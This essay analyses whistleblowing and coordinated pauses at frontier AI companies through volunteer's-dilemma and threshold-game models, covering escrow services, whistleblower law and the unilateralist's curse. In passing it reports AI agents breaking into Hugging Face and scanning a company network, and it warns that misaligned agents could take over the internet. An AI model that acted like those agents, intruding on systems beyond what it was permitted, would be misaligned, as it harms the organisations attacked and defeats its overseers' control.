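Research on ordinary workplace problems supports the prediction that people are less likely to speak up when others know the same thing. Hussain, Shu and colleagues studied teams at a large electronics company and ran two experiments (*The voice bystander effect*, 2019). Employees were less willing to raise a problem if several colleagues also knew about it, even after accounting for whether they felt safe speaking and thought it would help, according to a summary by Maryland Smith Research (2019). The researchers expected the effect to be strongest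 where colleagues got on well with managers, since each employee could then assume that someone else would report the problem. The studies measured individuals' willingness to speak, so they don't show how often a whole team stays silent.

### What speaking out can cost

Much of what an employee at an AI company risks by speaking out may be shares. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity when he left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after media coverage. Foreign employees who lose their jobs may also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, those on a common type of work visa generally have up to 60 days to find another sponsor.

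Companies can also sue. Jones (2025) reports in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* that Meta dismissed around 20 people for leaking to the press and took a former executive to court over her memoir. The leading AI companies hire from a small pool of people who know one another, so a reputation for leaking could make it harder for an engineer to find another job.

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) examined 30 cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020 to find out how often whistleblowers suffer such costs. The table gives ranges because the facts of some cases were unclear.

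| What happened to the whistleblower | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Some form of retaliation | 57–67% |
| Harassment | 27–37% |
| Unjust dismissal | 20–30% |
| Death threats | 13–23% |
| Harm to career | 43–57% |
| Benefit to career | 17–30% |

Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known whistleblowers whose reports succeeded, so the rates may not apply to people who report quietly or are not believed. Surveys of ordinary employees give no stable figure either. In the Ethics & Compliance Initiative's *Global Workplace Survey* (2018), 44% of US employees who reported misconduct said they suffered retaliation, up from 22% in 2013. The Initiative's 2021 survey put the share at 79%.

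Most of the whistleblowers in the 30 cases worked for the organization they reported, and about 80% of those were executives or mid-level employees. Their average age was 45. Half first reported the wrongdoing internally, but at least 83% eventually reported it to someone outside the organization. At least two thirds first reported it within a year of discovering it, which would be far too slow for an AI agent that can break into another company in days.

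Reporting is common when the matter is more routine. In the 2011 survey behind the Ethics Resource Center's *Inside the Mind of a Whistleblower* (2012), 65% of US employees who had seen misconduct said they reported it. If ten colleagues each had an independent 65% chance of reporting the same misconduct, at least one almost certainly would. The dilemma is therefore more serious for disclosures that could end someone's career.

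### Ten engineers and a concealed danger

Suppose ten engineers know that their company is hiding evidence that one of its systems is dangerous, and a single report would be enough to stop it. Each thinks that speaking out carries a 30% chance of losing a job and shares worth $2 million in total, so the expected cost, c, is $600,000. Each would pay up to $1 million to have the danger exposed, so b is $1 million. Most of that value would have to come from moral concern, since the disaster would mainly harm other people. Beri and Baker found signs of moral motives in at least 87% of their cases, though often alongside other motives, such as a grudge.

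A new law then cuts the chance of losing the job and shares to 15%, which halves c to $300,000. The table shows the mixed equilibrium for identical actors at both costs, at double the higher cost, and at half the lower one.

| Cost of speaking | Each of the ten speaks | Nobody speaks |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 million | 0% | 100% |
| $600,000 | 5.5% | 56.7% |
| $300,000 | 12.5% | 26.2% |
| $150,000 | 19.0% | 12.1% |

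The law cuts the chance that everyone stays silent from 57% to 26%. An engineer who was the only one to know would speak with or without it. If speaking initially cost $1.2 million, however, even a lone engineer would stay silent. Halving that cost would make a lone engineer speak, but ten engineers would still all stay silent more than half the time.

Real engineers would probably differ from one another more than this example assumes. One may depend on a visa while another is about to retire, so silence may be less likely than the table shows. A law lowers c only if employees expect it to work, because they decide based on what they think they will lose.

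There is good evidence that people report more when losing their job would cost them less. Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2020) found that employees filed more workplace safety complaints after large increases in unemployment benefits. Regulators also found more violations, so at least some of the extra complaints were valid. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely. However, unemployment benefits would replace only a small part of an AI engineer's pay and none of their lost shares.

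### What happened to employees who raised concerns

Months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, two employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) takes this account from a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite The New York Times. The lawmakers add that OpenAI left the warnings out of its August reply to an earlier letter. If the account is right, free riding does not explain the failure to fix the monitoring, because two people did volunteer and those with the power to act put the schedule first.

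In October 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Chan (2026) reports in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* that the company cited a "breach of trust" and said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI denied that the firings were about safety concerns or speaking out. Korbak said the company had objected to the way he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

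OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research. The three say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company. Whoever is right, colleagues have learned that contact with outside safety researchers can end in dismissal, and they may now expect to lose more by acting first (a higher c). The House Democrats asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, to promise not to fire employees who share safety information.

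The reason for a dismissal is disputed in other cases too. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody could prove such a firing was retaliation, and that this uncertainty discourages others from speaking up.

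Devin Kim, a former engineer at Elon Musk's company xAI, is suing over his firing. He alleges that a co-founder fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present to company leaders on AI safety. According to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026), xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, did not immediately comment. Kim has since become president of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, so his dismissal did not end his career in the field.

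An employee can avoid dismissal by resigning first. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher quit and said publicly that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all". *'Gambling with our lives'* (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026) reports that a senior colleague publicly agreed. LaCasse writes in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that the resignation was reportedly a main reason for a bipartisan AI safety bill in the Senate, so one person's act may have had a large effect. But the warning was a judgment about where AI is heading, which outsiders could already debate. An engineer who instead resigns over a hidden fault in a particular system loses access to any later evidence about it.

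### When nobody believes a single report

A company can dismiss one engineer's claim as a misunderstanding or a grudge. Doubt that anyone would act on a report discouraged reporting in at least 40% of Beri and Baker's cases. If a regulator will act only after two engineers report the danger, the ten engineers are in a threshold game.

Suppose each decides without knowing what the others will do, and bears c whether or not the regulator acts. A report now makes a difference only if exactly one colleague also reports. If each of the nine others reports with probability p, an engineer is indifferent when

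c/b = 9p(1 − p)<sup>8</sup>

The right-hand side, the probability that exactly one of the other nine engineers reports, never rises above 0.39. When c is $600,000, c/b is 0.6, so no value of p makes reporting worthwhile, and all ten stay silent. If protection halves c, there is an equilibrium in which each engineer reports 20% of the time. At least two then report 63% of the time, but 27% of the time exactly one reports and bears the cost for nothing. Everyone staying silent is also an equilibrium, even with the protection.

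Good evidence can remove the need for several people to come forward. A regulator might believe one engineer who brings internal test results, although taking them could expose the engineer to a lawsuit.

Two engineers who trusted each other could succeed even at the higher cost. If they agreed to report together, each would know that the regulator needed both reports, so neither could leave the reporting to the other. Each would receive a $1 million benefit at a cost of $600,000. But to find a partner, one of them would first have to reveal the concern to a colleague who might tell management.

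### Holding reports until others match them

*Information Escrows* (Ayres and Unkovic, 2012) proposes a way around this problem. A person gives an allegation to a trusted intermediary, who passes it on only after receiving a set number of similar ones. Nobody has to go first in public, and the people reporting do not know whether anyone reported before them. Their reports are also more credible, because they cannot copy allegations they have not seen.

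The nonprofit Psst offers such a service to technology and government workers. Its online Safe worked as follows in December 2025:

1. An employee describes the concern, preferably on a personal device that the employer cannot monitor.
2. The employee chooses whether Psst should send the deposit to its lawyers at once, keep it encrypted until there is a match, or simply store it with a date.
3. The employee can tag the deposit with the organization, department and type of concern.
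4. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two deposits seem to match, a lawyer decrypts them to check.
5. The lawyer contacts each depositor separately to discuss the legal options. Neither learns who the other is, and everything stays confidential until the depositor decides otherwise.

Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes prototypes, built by a Harvard research group, that could automate much of the work of holding employees' reports until enough of them match. The software first has to check that the person filing a report works for the company, without alerting the employer. In one method, the employee sends a computer-generated grocery list from a work address to a personal one. The company's mail server automatically adds a digital signature to the email, which proves that it came from a company account. The software then encrypts the report and splits it among independent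 servers. The servers release their pieces only when enough matching reports arrive, and only the intended recipient can decrypt the result.

Matching can help even when direct reporting fails completely. Suppose a deposit does an engineer no harm unless it is matched, everyone with a match then speaks, and two reports are enough. An engineer gains from depositing if exactly one colleague has also deposited. If two or more have, the extra deposit achieves nothing and the engineer still loses c. An engineer is therefore indifferent between depositing and not depositing when b times the chance that exactly one colleague deposits equals c times the chance that at least one does.

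| Cost of speaking | Two or more report directly | Two or more make a deposit |
|---|---|---|
| $600,000 | 0% | 30% |
| $300,000 | 63% | 69% |

The service helps most when c is high, but it does not end free riding, since each engineer would still rather that two others made the deposits. The results would be better if acting together also lowered c, as in the cost-synergy model. Psst's co-founder Jennifer Gibson told TIME that a company cannot immediately tell which member of a group supplied the information. She gave the example of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching its AI to oil companies. Psst took on that group before the Safe opened, so the case illustrates the advantage of acting as a group, but it is not evidence that the Safe's matching works.

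The main weakness is that some reports will never be matched. In the example with the higher cost, exactly one engineer makes a deposit 39% of the time. If that report would have been enough on its own, and the engineer would otherwise have gone to a regulator, the Safe has kept the danger hidden. Ayres and Unkovic therefore want depositors to remain free to complain directly, as Psst's depositors are. They think escrows are most useful where people underreport and more than one person is likely to know about the wrongdoing. According to Jones, AI companies increasingly restrict information to small groups, which makes a match less likely.

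Matching can also miss reports that belong together. One engineer might tag a fault as a security problem while a second might tag the same fault as a danger to the public, and neither might know enough to recognize the other's description. Broader tags would catch more such pairs but also bring in unrelated complaints. A match may also come too late to avert the danger.

Secrecy has limits too. Psst's lawyers can decrypt deposits, so a company might sue to obtain the key. Legal privilege gives some protection, but only against opponents who respect the law. A website is also slightly easier to compromise than a messaging app such as Signal. Requiring proof of employment would keep out strangers, but a loyal employee could still make a false deposit to find out whether anyone has complained. If only ten people knew about the danger, the company could question all ten once the story came out.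 Depositors who later speak publicly still face retaliation.

### Whistleblower law in late 2026

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars developers of the most advanced models from retaliating against certain employees who report catastrophic dangers, meaning those that could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. It also protects reports that a developer has violated the law. Employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the company with the power to act, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. An employee who told an outside research group or a journalist could not rely on these provisions.

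The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility. In the volunteer's dilemma, though, narrow coverage can make silence less likely than broad coverage would. Suppose the law halves c for three of the ten engineers and leaves it at $600,000 for the other seven. In one equilibrium, the seven leave the matter to those three, and the chance that nobody speaks is 16%, compared with 26% if the law protected all ten. But if the only people who know are outside the safety team, the law doesn't protect them, and the chance of silence stays at 57%.

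The proposed federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover more people and more kinds of danger. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill. To be protected, an employee would need only to reasonably believe that there is a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security. The amendment would also protect contractors. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that covering contractors may strengthen accountability but could require companies to add reporting channels.

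The difference in standards could have mattered at OpenAI in June 2026. An engineer who saw agents scanning the company's network might have had good reason to fear a break-in, but probably not 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law would have protected an employee who warned the government about this. Federal protections for private-sector workers mostly cover particular kinds of wrongdoing, and most state laws protect only reports of legal violations.

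The European Union's AI Act extends the 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. This protection is scheduled to begin on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an encrypted channel where people can anonymously report suspected breaches and answer officials' questions. If a worker suffers harm after reporting a breach, the directive requires the employer to prove that the harm had another cause. That would help in disputes like those over the OpenAI dismissals, where the employee may be unable to prove the company's motive. However, the directive protects reports of breaches, so an employee must connect a danger to a duty under EU law.

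Protection can reduce what a whistleblower loses by speaking, but a reward could offset the loss entirely. Under the US False Claims Act, private citizens can sue companies that defraud the government and keep part of the money recovered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos (2021), in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs*, found that larger financial incentives led to more lawsuits, and that the government joined a larger share of them. Beri and Baker recommend paying AI whistleblowers a percentage of any fine, possibly more than the 10–30% that the US Securities and Exchange Commission pays. They also suggest special visas for foreign whistleblowers, because a payment would not protect their immigration status.

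SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, so even a 30% share would bring at most $300,000. In the example, that would cover the whole remaining cost for an engineer who had legal protection and was certain of the reward. If only the first report earned a reward, the engineers might race to report, perhaps before checking their evidence. But few could count on payment: the SEC received about 25,000 tips in its 2024 fiscal year and paid 47 whistleblowers.

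Companies could also remove the need for anyone to come forward first. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) suggests that outside reviewers hold private interviews designed to keep employees anonymous. If a reviewer asked all ten engineers about the system, none of them would have to raise the problem unprompted, and the company could not infer from the interview alone that someone had complained. An engineer could still say nothing and hope that another would answer honestly, but would now have to conceal the danger when asked about it directly.

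## Stopping one's own work first, when one actor is not enough

One engineer's report can sometimes be enough to stop a dangerous system, but a company that halts its own development removes only the danger from its own system. Its rivals may still build a similar one, so the full benefit comes only if several companies stop.

Suppose five companies are each building a system that has an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 41%. It falls to 34% if one company stops and to 10% if four do. If any disaster would cost each company $100 billion, stopping is worth about $6.6 billion to a company that stops alone, but $10 billion to the last one to stop. If stopping costs each company $8 billion, none would stop alone, but each would stop if at least two others did. Both nobody stopping and everyone stopping are therefore equilibria.

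### When m of n must stop

A company that stops alone may achieve even less if rivals are close behind, since it may only change which company builds the system first. In a threshold game, stopping has no effect until m of the n companies have stopped.

Suppose four of the five companies must stop for a pause to succeed. The fifth could then be careful, because it would have no one left to race. A successful pause is worth $10 billion (b) to each company, and stopping costs a company $3 billion (c) whether or not the pause succeeds. The table shows one company's payoff in billions of dollars.

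| Other companies that stop | It stops | It continues |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | −3 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 0 |
| 4 | 7 | 10 |

Nobody stopping is an equilibrium, because a company that stopped alone would lose $3 billion and achieve nothing. Exactly four companies stopping is also an equilibrium, because each of the four gets $7 billion and would get nothing by backing out, while the fifth gets $10 billion and would get $3 billion less by joining. There are five equilibria of this kind, one for each company that could be left out. Three companies stopping is not an equilibrium, because each would save $3 billion by resuming work. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, a company's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do.

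Stopping makes a difference only if exactly three of the other four companies stop, so a company should stop only if it thinks the chance of that is above 30% (c/b). If it thinks each rival has an independent 50% chance of stopping, the chance that exactly three stop is 25%, so it continues. If it thinks each has a 75% chance, the figure is 42%, so it stops. At 95% the figure falls to 17%, because all four rivals will probably stop without it, so it continues and free rides. Pessimism about the others is a reason to act in the volunteer's dilemma, but here a company continues if it is either too pessimistic or too optimistic.

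### Organizing a group that needs several volunteers

In *Organizing for Collective Action*, Battaglini and Palfrey (2024) study what an organization can do for such a group if it can neither pay members nor force them to act. Each member knows only what it would itself lose by acting.

In one example, a community event needs three of ten people to give up an afternoon. The event is worth 0.5 to each person, and the burden of helping is between 0 and 1, depending on the person. The group could draw three names at random. Everyone would agree to this beforehand, since a 30% chance of bearing a burden of at most 1 is better than losing the event's value of 0.5. But anyone whose burden is above 0.5 would refuse to help after being drawn.

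A volunteer-based organization avoids this problem by first asking who is willing. If fewer than three people are, it asks nobody to help, so nobody wastes an afternoon. If three or more are, it picks exactly three at random. Each of the three then has a reason to help, because the event will fail if any of them backs out.

The improvement can be large. Suppose every cost between 0 and 1 is equally likely and all ten people follow the same rule. Without an organization, nobody helps, because the chance that exactly two others will help is never high enough to justify the risk. With the volunteer-based organization, people whose cost is below about 0.26 offer to help, and the event takes place about half the time. Free riding still does a lot of harm, because the event would take place about 95% of the time if everyone with a cost below 0.5 offered.

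Very large groups are harder to organize. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that as a group grows, success becomes nearly certain if the number of people it needs grows more slowly than n<sup>2/3</sup>, and nearly impossible if that number grows faster. If a group becomes a thousand times larger, the number it needs must grow less than a hundredfold. A rule that a tenth of all members must act therefore makes success nearly impossible in a large enough group. Under that rule, an unorganized group has no chance above a certain size, while an organized group's chance falls slowly and it may still succeed with thousands of members. For societies of many millions, they conclude that only an institution with the power to compel people would work.

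### When actors can wait and see

Companies can decide at different times. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) models a group whose members can act at any time, see who has already acted, and cannot take back an action. International agreements often develop this way. More than a year passed before a quarter of countries had ratified the 1992 United Nations climate convention, and more than two years before half had.

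If one volunteer is enough, somebody always acts eventually, as long as at least one member would gain more than they lose by acting. When the group needs two or more, volunteering can stop for good, even if enough members would have been willing. Members cannot tell whether the others are delaying or would never act, so they become more pessimistic with each period in which nobody acts.

Suppose, for example, that a pause needs two companies, the benefit b to each is $10 billion, and the cost c of stopping is $3 billion. Each company is willing to join a pause but thinks there is a 50% chance that the other would never stop. If one stops, a willing rival will follow, because following earns it $7 billion instead of nothing. Stopping first is therefore worth $2 billion on average, but waiting avoids the risk of losing $3 billion without getting a pause.

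If we ignore the small loss from a short delay, there is an equilibrium in which each willing company stops in the first month with a probability of 57%. If neither company stops that month, each lowers its estimate of the probability that the other is willing from 50% to 30%. Stopping first is then no longer worth more than doing nothing, and neither ever stops. When both companies are willing, there is an 18% chance of this outcome.

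In this example, the first company to stop reduces the number still needed and proves that it is willing, which removes the risk for the company that follows. In larger groups, early action can restart a stalled process, but too few others may follow.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had delayed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. The company wanted time to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. ABC News reported in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

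Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and more than 100 staff are moving to work on safety and security, according to *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). The company will wait 14 days before its researchers can use a new frontier model to help make later models more capable.

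Amodei had explained in September why he wanted to slow down. AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, and progress had sped up drastically since about the summer. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents as badly aligned as those that attacked Hugging Face could be capable enough to take over the entire internet. He thought slowing down had made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about these dangers from them, but that current models would give researchers plenty to study.

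But he rejects stopping altogether. He believes that companies can build AI safely, that its benefits are great, and that authoritarian states must not build it first. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely.

The delay will probably have only a small effect on when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, reports a median estimate from the group's model that it will set back dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is much shorter than the six-week delay because Anthropic's other research continues. The 14-day wait could matter more. The group estimates that if Anthropic kept to it as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.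 Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which the group estimates would delay these milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. The group stresses that its estimates for this longer wait are very uncertain.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers 14 days hopelessly inadequate. He compares the industry to a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 85 km/h.

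It is unclear how much the delay hurts Anthropic. Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial", because the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Hornstein reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI ‘Pacing’ Spooks Some Startup Customers* that some startup customers were worried when the two companies first promised to slow down in September. Yet Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. Share prices move for many reasons, but investors evidently did not treat the news as a disaster. A short delay that does a company little harm is easier for others to copy, but it is also weaker evidence that the company would accept a long one.

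### Would other companies follow?

Amodei's case for moving first is based on what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and he asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join. He writes that those companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Customers and journalists can apply similar pressure. He thinks this works best when the company setting the example is in the lead.

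In the threshold game, this pressure lowers c for the followers or makes continuing less attractive to them. If a practice attracts recruits, that benefit can outweigh its drawbacks, in which case no threshold is needed. But better recruiting may not make up for losing a lead to a rival, so the mechanism is more convincing for publishing safety research than for a long halt in training.

The early evidence is mixed. Later on November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage. OpenAI had already paused some training after the Hugging Face breach, so it was not simply following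 Anthropic. On November 29, Google DeepMind had credited AI's ability to improve itself for a leap in its Gemini models.

The case against stopping first is that it may hand the lead to someone less careful. In a comment on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), RogerDearnaley illustrates this with a company that sees an 80% chance of a good outcome if it moves fast itself, but only 60% if a rival moves fast in its place.

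The calculation changes if stopping might lead the others to stop. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95% if everyone slows down. Stopping first is then worthwhile if the others are more than 57% likely to follow. If the company thought its rivals were almost as safe as itself, with a 75% chance of a good outcome, it would need only a 25% chance that they would follow. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how dangerous each company thinks its rivals are. The companies cannot all be the safest, but each has a reason to continue if it believes that it is.

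Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that by staying at the front to influence others, Anthropic also encourages them to race toward superintelligence. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume research as slowly as possible without losing to China.

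A pause that ends after six weeks also does little to reduce the number of companies that still need to stop. If Anthropic resumes in January and a second company stops in February, the two are never stopped at the same time. In the two-company example, the second company could follow safely because the first could not go back. An option to resume keeps the first company from giving up too much, but it makes following riskier.

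### What signing a statement can reveal

Employees of rival companies found a less demanding way to show they were willing to slow down than stopping their own work first. Their July 2026 statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to help prepare for slowing AI development. It had more than 1,200 signatories at first and later 1,386, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI also endorsed it as companies.

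In the statement, the signatories do not ask any company to slow down now. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". Another, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helps create common knowledge that companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something, knows that the others know it, and so on. In the two-company example, both companies failed to act because neither knew the other was willing. Common knowledge of their willingness would have solved the problem.

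But a signature is only weak evidence of willingness to stop, because signing is much easier than stopping. The wording also attracted people who disagree about what should happen next. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* praises the statement for requiring agreement only on getting ready, while the critic Nate Soares, whom it quotes, complains that phrases such as "may need" make the danger sound milder than it is. A stronger statement would probably have attracted fewer signatures but revealed more about what each signatory would do.

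The signatures were also spread unevenly across companies. An early count found 546 at Anthropic (9.8% of its staff listed on LinkedIn), 350 at OpenAI (3.3%) and 199 at Google and its AI lab DeepMind (1.9%). These percentages include staff who do no AI research, and senior researchers signed at a higher rate. xAI was notably absent. If a pause needs every leading company, strong support at Anthropic cannot make up for a lack of support elsewhere.

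Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports experts' view that companies want neutral, government-backed rules that apply to all of them at once and let someone check that a slowdown is real. Amodei adds that there is a reason to involve the government because the law makes some useful agreements between competitors difficult, so companies cannot simply arrange a joint pause among themselves.

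### Promising to stop only if others do

Under a conditional pledge proposed in May 2026, researchers at leading AI companies would promise to stop working on more capable AI for a set number of months, but they would have to stop only if enough of their peers across the industry made the same promise. They could take leave, walk out, or come to work but refuse to do anything except safety research. The idea drew partly on biologists' decision to halt their own work on mirror life, organisms built from mirror images of natural molecules.

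The proposal would begin with a survey of what conditions researchers would accept. A website would then publish the number of pledges at each company without naming the company. Nobody had agreed to organize the effort when the idea was published.

A pledge that takes effect only when enough actors sign removes the risk of acting alone. Suppose the five companies in the earlier example could sign one that requires four signatures. A company that signs when too few others do now gets 0 instead of −3, so it loses nothing by signing early. It would refuse only if it disliked the joint pause or expected the pause to go ahead without it.

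That last reason is ordinary free riding, and the threshold affects it. If the pledge required all five signatures, no company could benefit from the pause without signing, but a single refusal would block it. If each company independently had a 90% chance of signing, there would be a 59% chance that all five signed and a 92% chance that at least four did.

A similar trade-off arises once the pledge takes effect. If five companies sign and only four must stop, any one of them can break its promise without ending the pause. Battaglini and Palfrey's volunteer-based organization would solve this by asking exactly four to stop, so that each knows the pause depends on it. But then a single broken promise would end the pause. If each company kept its word 95% of the time, the pause would hold 81% of the time with four companies asked to stop, and 98% of the time with five.

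If individual researchers were the signatories and the threshold were a fixed share of the workforce, it would become harder to reach as the workforce grew. Publishing the number of signatures could encourage people to sign when the total was close to the threshold, but could discourage them if it stayed low, as quiet periods do in Battaglini and Palfrey's model. In theory, signing would still be worthwhile when the total was low, but only if it had no downside for the signer.

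### Checking promises and protecting signers

Signing is risky if an employer can identify the signers. The organizers would need to confirm that each signer works at an AI company, but doing so through a message to a work address could reveal the pledge to the employer. The Harvard prototypes for matching whistleblowers' reports offer one way to prove employment more discreetly. But the researchers would lose their secrecy once they stopped work, and they would then run the same risks as whistleblowers, such as losing their jobs or visas.

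Acting together would make dismissal less likely, but that protection may be shrinking. METR believes that help from AI accounts for much of the recent speed-up at Anthropic. As AI does more of the research, a walkout hurts the company less and slows development less.

Someone would also have to check that those who promised to stop had done so. A researcher on leave could still advise former colleagues, and a company could describe an ordinary gap between training runs as a pause. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and moved its computers to later stages of training. A third reader replied that someone inside would expose the deception. Verification would then depend on employees who may each hope that a colleague speaks first.

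Amodei proposes that every leading company admit outside evaluators, as Anthropic has begun to do. He considers this the key to verifying any promise to slow down, and compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place in banks. The evaluators could tell a real halt from a gap in the schedule if they could see a company's training plans and what its computers were doing.

However, evaluators at one company cannot tell it whether a rival has stopped unless the rival admits evaluators too. The problem is hardest across borders. The May proposal would ideally include researchers at the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they may face closer government scrutiny as well as the loss of their jobs. The pledge might never take effect if the threshold included them, but if it left them out, American researchers could stop work without knowing whether anyone in China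 would do the same.

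## Naming who must act without causing mistaken shutdowns

Measures that make companies quicker to stop a dangerous AI system can also make them quicker to stop a harmless one. Suppose ten companies can each shut down a system that a hospital group uses to schedule operations, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. If every company acts on its own judgment, one mistake shuts the system down, and the chance of at least one mistake is about 40%.

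The unilateralist's curse is the rise in the chance of a mistaken action as more actors, each judging alone, are able to take it. If each of n actors has probability e of making the mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the probability that at least one acts wrongly is 1 − (1 − e)<sup>n</sup>. The name comes from *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016). The actors in the paper's model want only what is best for everyone and have no bias toward acting. Each estimates, with some error, whether acting would do more good than harm. Even if their average estimate is accurate, the actor with the most favorable estimate determines whether the action happens.

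"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same and had not. Austin expected little harm, but the rabbits multiplied into one of the country's worst pests.

### When mistakes do more harm than inaction

Free riding partly protects the hospital from mistaken shutdowns, because a firm that thinks the system is dangerous may still leave the shutdown to others. To compare mistaken shutdowns with missed dangers, suppose that one suspicious incident in ten is dangerous. Each firm recognizes a real danger 90% of the time and mistakes a harmless system for a dangerous one 5% of the time, independently of the others. A firm that judges the system dangerous is therefore right two times in three. A real danger that nobody stops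 costs the public $100 million, and a mistaken shutdown costs the hospital and its patients $20 million.

| Who may act | Real danger, nobody acts | Harmless system shut down | Average loss per incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten firms, c/b = 0.2 | 26% | 7% | $3.8 million |
| Ten firms, c/b = 0.02 | 2% | 17% | $3.2 million |
| Ten firms that always act on their own judgment | Almost 0% | 40% | $7.2 million |
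| One firm that always acts on its own judgment | 10% | 5% | $1.9 million |

The first two rows use the mixed equilibrium. When acting is expensive for the firms, inaction accounts for about two thirds of the loss, while mistaken shutdowns account for almost all of it when acting is cheap.

The result also depends on how much a mistaken shutdown harms other people. If the hospital could restart the system within minutes and lost only $1 million, the average loss would be $0.4 million with ten firms that always acted on their own judgment, compared with $1.0 million with one firm. Once a mistaken shutdown costs more than about $3.2 million, one firm does better than ten that always act. Restarting the system would not undo the harm to a patient whose operation came too late. An electric utility that used AI to balance supply and demand could have a blackout before anyone noticed the mistake.

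Bostrom and colleagues expect the unilateralist's curse to be milder when people can reverse an action, though they may waste effort undoing one another's decisions. The AI Kill Switch Act, the House bill on shutdown orders, would make the Secretary of Homeland Security consider gentler steps when setting rules for companies, including slowing a system, disabling one of its capabilities, and moving whatever depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. A hospital with a tested backup would lose less from a mistaken shutdown, so the companies could justify acting on weaker evidence.

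### A designated responder and a deputy

A designated responder, a person or body named in advance as the one who must act, reduces n to one. In the table, a single firm does better on both counts than ten firms with a high cost of acting, because it has nobody to wait for and no other firm can add its own mistake.

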